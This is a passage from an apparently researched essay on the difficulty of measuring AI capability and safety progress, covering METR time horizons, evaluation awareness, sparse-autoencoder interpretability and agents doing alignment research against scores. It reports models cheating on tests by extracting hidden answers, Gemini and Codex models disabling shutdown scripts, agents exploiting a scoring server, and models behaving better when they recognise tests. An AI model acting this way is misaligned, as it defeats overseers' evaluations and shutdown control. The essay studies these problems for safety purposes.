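The new tasks shortened the other two doubling times mainly because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models themselves hadn't changed. METR thought the new set was better and worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated".

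Even the larger set soon became too easy. A February progress report by METR (2026) describes it as nearly saturated, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The critical post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and the original set had only 14 tasks in that range. Another weakness is that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it thought would take at least eight hours.

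OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a new kind of problem in June. It exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its usual software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its time horizon in three ways:

- Counting the cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
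- Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the aim is to predict who could use the model for honest work. But finding a hidden answer takes skill, and that skill matters to someone worried about a model escaping its controls.

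METR changed its measure again in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

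This is closer to what people want to know about AI doing research, but it is harder to express as a speed. Nobody can say how many doublings lie between "clearly below" and "borderline above". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Companies' own records are even more relevant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Using similar records, Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI has an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

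Part of this gap is unsurprising, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows the code could finish much sooner. Records of real work are also hard to compare over time, because researchers may give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve. The success rate could then stay flat even during rapid progress.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that measuring speed requires a scale on which every step is the same size, as one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 5° as at 25°. A benchmark can rank models correctly without having equal steps. Going from 40% to 50% might take a much larger improvement than going from 80% to 90%, or a much smaller one. Time horizons are at least measured in hours, but it is unclear whether moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks is the same size of improvement as moving from 10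 hours to 20.

### A safety score of zero

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's existing tests. But models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. When Anthropic partly suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition in Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose to about 8%.

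The second figure may not be the model's true rate either. Anthropic only partly suppressed the awareness, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because interfering with a model's internals may make it misbehave for other reasons.

A trend line based on the original tests would have ended at zero, and a funder could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had solved the problem. The meaning of a line that ends at 8% depends on the previous model's rate. If that rate was 16%, Anthropic halved the problem and, at the same pace, would need three more models to reach 1%. If it was 8%, Anthropic made no progress, and if it was 4%, the problem doubled. To find out the previous rate, Anthropic would also have to suppress evaluation awareness in the previous model, whose original score may have been too low as well.

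Evaluation awareness alone can make successive models appear safer. Suppose three successive models all misbehave 10% of the time when they don't recognise a test, and never when they do. If the first recognises 20% of tests, the second 50% and the third 90%, their measured rates will be 8%, 5% and 1%. The developer would see an eightfold improvement, although all three models misbehave equally often outside the tests.

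METR took this possibility seriously with GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's obvious cheating partly reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this cheating, since they might have learned to evade detection. A falling rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean either that models are behaving better or that they are hiding misbehaviour better, as in Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem.

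A safety team under pressure to show progress therefore has a reason to keep an outdated test. If it switches to a test that the model doesn't recognise, its reported figure might rise from 0% to 8%, which would look like a failure even though the team has only learned more about the same model. Anthropic did run the harder test, so companies can resist this pressure, but a funder who rewards a falling figure makes that more difficult.

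### What safety planners can learn from speed

Capability trends are most useful for deciding when to prepare. In METR's January table, the longest time horizon was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Reaching a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, would take almost exactly five doublings. That would take about 32 months at the doubling time since 2019, 21 months at the one since 2023, and 14 to 15 months at the one since 2024. A company that needed two years to protect its models from theft would finish before then only at the slowest of these rates.

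A rough trend is still useful for correcting plans. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she didn't take the estimate literally, but it was enough to convince her that she should expect faster progress.

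Anthropic has tied some of its precautions to how much AI speeds up its research. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the threshold is when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its AI harder to steal. In August, the company didn't believe it had reached this point.

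METR's November study of Anthropic was inconclusive. Its best estimate was that progress had become about twice as fast, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate depends on which models METR includes, and an earlier figure that left out the newest unreleased models was 1.7 times. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

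thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra's reading that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's help makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put Anthropic slightly below it. With so much uncertainty, it seems safer for Anthropic to take the precautions before anyone can prove that it has to. If a safety plan allowed 18 months at the old pace of progress, METR's range would leave between 6 and 14 months.

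None of these figures shows whether safeguards are keeping up with capabilities. Two companies could have identical capability trends while one catches 90% of its models' attempts to avoid monitoring and the other catches 10%. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research and didn't try to assess the model's alignment. A planner can use such work to estimate how much time she has, but to judge whether that is enough time, she also needs to know how well safeguards work on current models. Measuring that raises the same problem as Sonnet 4.5's score.

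Anthropic's R&D Automation Index has a different limitation. It is the company's own rating of the share of its AI research that AI leads, so it does not measure speed. If AI led a quarter of the research and did it ten times as fast, while the rest took as long as before, research as a whole would be only about 1.3 times as fast. The index could also understate AI's effect, because AI can help with research that people lead. Infobae reports that Anthropic's research advances mainly through people leading the work with AI's help.

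Self-rating adds further uncertainty. People may gradually change what they count as "leading" a project, and a company may have commercial or political reasons to prefer a high or a low number. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its latest model lets them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. The index is probably more useful as a warning that people are handing over control of research than as a measure of research speed.

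### Ways to keep a comparison

When researchers replace a test, they can run the old and new versions side by side for a while. METR did this in January, but only for 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. Each evaluation also takes at least one to two weeks.

For safety tests, this could help expose evaluation awareness. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 12% of cases on the old test and 14% on the new one, while the latest model's rates are 0% and 9%. Misbehaviour has disappeared on the old test but fallen by only about a third on the new one. The latest model's wider gap between the two tests would be a reason to suspect that it recognises the old one. Researchers could check by suppressing its evaluation awareness on both tests, but they would need access to its internals, which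 outside evaluators often lack.

Evaluators can also keep their test items secret, as CASP's organisers do. About 85% of METR's tasks are private. When METR used only these, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the model was very good at the kind of problem found in a few of the public tasks. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the tasks or the scoring. It doesn't stop a model from noticing that a situation is artificial, or from breaking into the hidden answers during the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

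Publishing a range has fewer drawbacks, but ordinary confidence intervals cover only some of the uncertainty. If Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 8% of the time, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 independent tests would be about 1 in 4,000. A statistician who didn't know about evaluation awareness would be very confident that the true rate was below 8%, and more tests of the same kind would make her more confident.

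Evaluators can deal with this by reporting a separate result for each reasonable scoring rule and test condition, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but then nobody gets a simple answer. A funder who insisted on one number would have to choose between an estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon that is slightly shorter than Opus 4.6's and one that is more than 20 times as long.

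## A case history: interpretability research and its metrics

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model instead of judging it only by its answers. If they could read a model's goals, or detect when it was lying, developers would depend less on behavioural tests that models can learn to recognise. In 2024, much of the field worked on a technique called the sparse autoencoder and judged its progress by a score that was easy to calculate. A leading team at Google DeepMind later decided that it had learned very little from this approach about whether the technique was useful.

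### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. Each number is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated things. Models seem to store more concepts than there are numbers in the list, with each concept spread over many numbers.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of "features", most of which are inactive at any moment. It typically has far more features than the list has numbers. The autoencoders DeepMind released for its Gemma models have from about 16,000 to a million features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, describe a feature that was active on passages about natural selection, mutation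 and adaptation.

If x is the original list of activations, the autoencoder produces a reconstruction, x̂:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, and dᵢ is a list of numbers that stays the same for every text and represents what the feature adds to x̂. The constant b is also a list. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences between each number in the list and its reconstructed value. S(f) is a penalty for using features. Early designs added up the features' activity, and some later ones counted the active features. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. If λ is high, only a few features are active and people can hope to understand them, but the reconstruction is poor. If λ is zero, the autoencoder can use thousands of features at once, and the result may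 be no easier to understand than the original list.

To find out how much the reconstruction error matters, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and test how well it predicts the next word. The model's prediction loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Researchers then calculate:

loss recovered = (D − R) / (D − O)

O is the loss of the original model, R is the loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations, and D is the loss when researchers delete the activations. If O is 2.0, R is 2.4 and D is 10, the autoencoder recovers 95% of the loss, even though the rise of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct next word about a third less probability than before. The score is high partly because deleting the activations raises the loss so much.

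An autoencoder can usually recover more loss by using more features, so researchers compare designs at the same sparsity, typically measured as the average number of features active on each word. A new design counted as progress if it recovered more loss than the old one when both averaged, say, 60 active features.

### A year of better scores

Interest in sparse autoencoders grew after researchers at Anthropic published promising results in October 2023. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight designs that appeared between then and December 2024. Six of them came out between late April and the end of July 2024, two on the same day. The newer designs reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity.

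Google DeepMind's team, which contributed to this work, said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had not learned much in the first six months about whether autoencoders could make activations interpretable. A perfect reconstruction from a few features would have been a great result, but nobody could say what a researcher could do with 97% reconstruction that she couldn't do with 95%. In the CASP protein contest, by contrast, a higher score meant that a prediction was closer to the protein's real shape.

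A real improvement could also worsen the score. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind described a problem with penalties that count active features, which control only how often features are active on average. Ten features that are each active on 5% of words receive the same penalty as one that is active on half of all words and nine that never are. The autoencoders therefore developed some features that were active very often and that people often couldn't interpret. Smith and colleagues changed the penalty, which removed most of these features. By their measure, the features became no harder to interpret, and perhaps slightly easier, but reconstruction got slightly worse at the same sparsity, so someone choosing designs by reconstruction alone would have rejected the change.

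Researchers couldn't check directly whether the features were the right ones, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features, which shows that they can miss most of the features even when a correct set exists. Real models may be organised differently from artificial data, so the 9% isn't an estimate of the share of a language model's concepts that autoencoders find.

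### Results on practical tasks

Farrell and colleagues tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They tested each model only on the WMDP questions it had originally answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, which made lucky guesses unlikely. For one model, this left 172 of the 1,273 questions.

Whenever a relevant feature became active, the researchers forced it to a negative value. On one question, setting the natural-selection feature to zero had no noticeable effect, but setting it to about −20 moved the model from more than 99% probability on the correct answer to more than 99% on a wrong one. By changing 10 to 20 features, they could suppress much of the knowledge they were testing.

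At similar levels of forgetting, using the autoencoder did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, than an existing method that retrains the model. But it appeared to increase the prediction loss on ordinary web text by less, and this was the kind of measure that the field had been using to judge autoencoders.

In a separate test, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe computes a weighted sum of all the activations. The team expected that a probe using only a few interpretable features would learn fewer accidental patterns and therefore work better on unfamiliar data.

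The team trained both kinds of probe to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe with one feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features did very well on familiar data but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

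Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. With one of DeepMind's released autoencoders, this lowered the probes' score by about 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered little on familiar data but more on unfamiliar data.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. Probes built from features did better than simpler methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. They also tried conditions where they thought features should help, such as very few examples or many wrong labels, and found no overall advantage. Newer autoencoder designs produced better reconstructions than older ones, but not significantly better probes.

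One possible reason for the failures is that a feature can partly represent particular English words even when its label describes a concept. In one case, a feature that seemed to represent mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase in English. After the researchers translated the test sentences into French, it scored only 0.64 and was completely inactive on the French phrase.

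Results on practical tasks can also mislead if the comparison is weak. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the feature probes use every word of a text, their success rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The rate fell to 8.7% once the simpler methods could also use every word effectively. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say this happened repeatedly, and that they had really wanted the autoencoders to do better.

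A commenter on that post argued that even an ideal autoencoder might fail these tests, because the model may not represent the answer in the layer that the researchers examine, or the answer may depend on many features. A linear probe could still combine many weak clues. Smith and colleagues had similar doubts after seeing their own results. The tests are therefore good evidence that current autoencoders are a poor way to detect something researchers can already specify, but weaker evidence about whether autoencoders help people understand a model.

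Sparse autoencoders do seem to help when researchers don't know what to look for. A feature for question marks led Smith and colleagues to notice that only the harmless examples in their training data contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws, though with more work.

DeepMind's team deprioritized autoencoder research in March 2025 because it thought the technique wasn't useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort. It didn't recommend that everyone stop. Work on unlearning with autoencoders has continued, for example in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

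This history is strong evidence that researchers can spend a lot of effort improving a convenient score while learning little about what they want to know, but much weaker evidence that funders or deadlines were responsible. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recalls the attraction of having a number to improve, but he doesn't mention anyone demanding it. A commenter who had doubted this kind of research for years blamed the field's "genius worship" instead. The unlearning study and the 113-task comparison both came out of MATS, so a short programme that expects tangible output helped to correct the mistake.

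### Two weeks, ten years and the simplest method

DeepMind's team did not conclude that it should measure less. It blamed its slow progress on a bad metric, and the policy it announced in December 2025 asks researchers to choose better ones. For a project on evaluation awareness, the steps would be:

1. Explain how the work could help advanced AI go well. In this case, developers need to know how future models behave when they don't think anyone is testing them.
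2. Choose a more specific goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping models from acting differently during tests.
3. Find a proxy task on a current model, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in a model that already shows it.
4. Try to solve the task, and change it if it stops tracking the goal.

A proxy task is worth using only if success would convince the researcher that she had made progress toward the goal. Loss recovered fails this test. The team thinks a researcher can also start without a proxy task, by exploring something that makes her curious, preferably in a realistic setting where useful findings are likely. She should set a time limit, which the team tries to keep to two weeks, and then look for a task that would show whether her idea is right. If she can't find such a task, she can set one more time limit or move on.

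Under the policy, researchers should also try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. The team did this after finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The model's reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear that shutting down took priority over the maths, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

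The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that could be useful in two to five. It would want quick feedback even if very powerful AI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that researchers can check. Critics of the policy mostly doubt this premise.

### Curiosity without a plan

One commenter on DeepMind's post objected that asking how research will be useful can steer people away from the most important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have known in advance how their theories would change the world, and that they might have done much less if they had considered only plans that seemed likely to work within ten years.

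The Google DeepMind team accepts that this may be true and says its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. It thinks some of the field should do it, but expects that researchers currently do too much because they enjoy it, though it admits that it finds the balance hard to judge. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The examples of Newton and Darwin can't settle the question, because people rarely remember the scientists whose curiosity led nowhere.

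DeepMind's own post provides better evidence for the objection. It describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works. One of the team's projects began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a pattern in the activations that seemed to represent the model's assistant persona. They could only then ask something testable, such as whether strengthening the pattern would make the model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind says the project might have made no progress if the team had started with proxy tasks. The work that revealed Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden misbehaviour also began with someone wondering what would happen.

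DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is plenty left to discover, so most researchers shouldn't expect the same success. This is plausible, but two successes by one team aren't enough to tell how often such freedom produces results, on that team or elsewhere.

The two-week limit may also be less restrictive than it sounds. In Manso's model, short contracts discourage exploration because a worker can lose her job after an early failure. A DeepMind researcher who abandons an idea after two weeks presumably keeps her salary and can try another approach to the same problem. A MATS fellow has only ten weeks, so the same rule would probably make her more cautious.

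### When the proxy task goes wrong

DeepMind admits that its proxy tasks are vulnerable to Goodhart's law. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model's reasoning includes a statement like "I should lie now". The detector could score very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

In the unlearning study, the retraining method that did better than autoencoders greatly reduced one model's score on the dangerous questions with little effect on its other answers. But the retrained model chose option A on 62% of questions, compared with 25% before. Other researchers restored much of the lost knowledge by removing a single pattern from the activations of a model retrained this way. The method that did better on the proxy task had therefore hidden some of the knowledge without erasing it.

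DeepMind advises researchers to keep looking for ways their proxy could depart from their goal. That search depends on the researcher's own judgement, which the proxy task was supposed to check. Still, a researcher who has written down her goal can compare the task with it. The people who spent 2024 improving reconstruction scores had no agreed way to tell how much improvement would be enough.

A related worry is that researchers will put scores ahead of understanding. Looking inside a model is slow and expensive, and if researchers always have to beat a simple prompt, they may drop work that teaches them something but doesn't beat it. DeepMind replies that a proxy task can be a test of understanding. In one project, researchers found features that seemed to indicate whether a model recognised a person or thing. They reasoned that changing these features should change whether the model said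 it didn't know an answer. When they changed them, the model invented answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or said "I don't know" to easy ones.

The two-week rule works well when an idea leads to a prediction that someone can test soon. A partly developed theory of how models form goals may not lead to one for years, and the rule would count against it even if it was right.

Stopping at the simplest successful method can also leave researchers with an explanation that doesn't predict how other models will behave. DeepMind's explanation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown was good enough to fix Gemini's behaviour, but the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instructions. DeepMind's researchers couldn't examine those models, and could only guess that training on coding puzzles had made them more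 likely to disable the script.

### Detecting model problems by 2027

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a more ambitious target of using interpretability to reliably detect model problems by 2027. Whether this is realistic depends largely on what "reliably" means.

If the goal is for researchers to examine a model and be confident that nothing harmful is hidden in it, the evidence is discouraging. DeepMind's team considers near-complete understanding far out of reach. When researchers make autoencoders larger, they find features that the smaller ones missed, so they can't treat any list of features as complete.

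Detecting specific, known problems seems much more achievable, and Smith and colleagues' linear probe already has a nearly perfect score on one such task. But it could still raise many false alarms. If the probe's ratings of harmful and harmless requests followed two bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.999 would let it catch about 98.6% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 1.4% of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 was harmful, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more harmful requests. The probe could still serve as a first filter that takes little compute, with a slower check for whatever it flagged.

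Deception by the model itself is harder because researchers have few natural examples in which they know a model was lying and not just mistaken. DeepMind thinks it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until they have better examples. A team that has to show reliable detection by 2027 can't easily wait, and may have to rely on models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. In one test of this kind, researchers had to discover a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. DeepMind points out that they could find the goal partly by searching a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents. A developer looking for a goal that arose by accident might have no such documents.

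## Experiments with AI agents that do safety research against a score

Once a safety problem has a score, an AI agent can work on it by proposing an idea, running the experiment, reading the score and trying again. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic published two large experiments of this kind. Agents might take over the measurable work and free people to do the work that is harder to measure, or they might only add to the kind of work that pressure for quick progress already favours.

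### A score for supervising stronger AI

The score in the first experiment came from an OpenAI team with a deadline. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), and said it would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike discussed this plan in episode *24* (2023) of the podcast AXRP. OpenAI was optimistic partly because "we have increasingly useful metrics for progress".

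The team had no superhuman AI to practise on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used a weak model in place of the human supervisors and a stronger model in place of the superhuman AI:

1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task.
2. The teacher answered new questions, and they trained a large model, the student, on those answers, mistakes included.
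3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. This is the ceiling.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), continued to use PGR.

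Burns and colleagues liked this set-up because it worked with any task and any pair of models and gave fast feedback without involving people. They soon found that, on language tasks with the weakest teacher and the strongest student, rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But on predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, which is closer to how companies train models, simple training on the teacher's answers gave a PGR of only about 0.1.

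They also explained how the stand-in could mislead. A superhuman AI may be very good at imitating human judgement, including its errors, while today's students may be worse at imitating a small model's errors. The students' training data also included a great deal of human writing, in which the abilities that researchers were trying to draw out had already appeared. Superhuman abilities might be harder to draw out.

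PGR also counts every mistake equally. Suppose two students each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly. The first makes scattered mistakes, while the second is confidently wrong on 25 questions that its teacher can't judge. They have the same PGR, but a supervisor would have much more trouble catching the second student's errors. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) treats confident errors in the teacher's blind spots as one way this kind of training can fail, and argues that overall accuracy isn't enough to understand them.

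The team lasted less than a year. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI moved the work into its other research teams. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never provided the computing power it had promised.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Leike later worked on the first Anthropic experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues published in April 2026 as *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, both tiny by current standards. Both again had to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer.

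Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days. Each agent had its own workspace and access to a server that scored its predictions, and all nine shared a forum and code store. The best method reached 0.97, and the whole effort cost about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents. They worked a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112. The agents could invent new methods, while the researchers tuned known ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so part of their 0.97 score may come from selecting methods that happened to suit the test data.

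Some agents exploited the scoring. On maths and coding tasks they found ways to get the right answers without learning anything from the weak teacher, and some used the scoring server itself to gain an unfair advantage. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says the researchers disqualified the entries they detected. But Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. This happened on a problem that Anthropic had chosen because it was unusually easy to score.

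The agents also needed help to keep their ideas varied, so the researchers started each one with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and progressed more slowly, although they still reached almost three times the human score. People who pursue the same score can converge too, but they bring different training and opinions, which nine copies of one model don't have.

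### Whether the ideas worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas to maths and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best idea scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where the score was about twice the human-tuned result. This is hard to explain by luck with the original test data. The second idea scored 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

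The researchers also tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production, and Anthropic also calls the idea the agents' "most effective method" in its summary. But in their detailed account, Wen and colleagues identify it as an idea that had scored 0.78, while the winning method scored 0.97. They suspect they drew out the larger model's preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the winning method, but the experiment still produced no demonstrated improvement to a production model.

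### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment used several scores for each problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one alignment failure at a time. The agents retrained a small model to do better on three to five safety benchmarks, with about 30 minutes on one processor for each attempt. They couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

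For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated c, the share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined the n benchmarks with a geometric mean:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. If it closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, it scores zero. An agent therefore can't do well by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

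The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives these results for the winning methods:

| Failure | Example of the behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document | 79% |
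| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
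| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every failure, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though none had more than 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues then tested the retrained models with Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and found them safer in almost every comparison.

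The size of the improvement was less consistent. The winning method for deception closed 82% of the benchmark gap, but the model's Petri score, where lower is safer, fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well, at 5.4. For prompt injection, the method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered the Petri score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winning method lowered it only slightly further, to 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited just four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether the gains level off. If they do, the agents spent much of their time on improvements that mattered mainly to the benchmarks.

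Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others meant to measure the same failure, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed only 2.0% on the other. This is unusually direct evidence that work to raise a score can fail to improve what the score is meant to measure.

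Even with a larger set of tests, someone still had to anticipate shortcuts. In another trial, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring attempt scored 48, but it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers had added a check for this in advance, so they rejected that attempt, and the winner scored 22. Without the check, they would have chosen a model that looked much safer but was less useful.

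### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap. The margin was much smaller on deception, where Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human idea.

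The researchers never got to see a score and try again, so someone whose idea improved three benchmarks but left a fourth unchanged would get zero. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best favours lucky attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between the researchers and the agents, and they add that the strongest researchers at leading companies might have done better.

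They also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't help. This is better evidence that agents don't need a person's suggestions on such problems, because the agents could improve their methods in both sets of runs. But people still chose the failures, the benchmarks and the checks.

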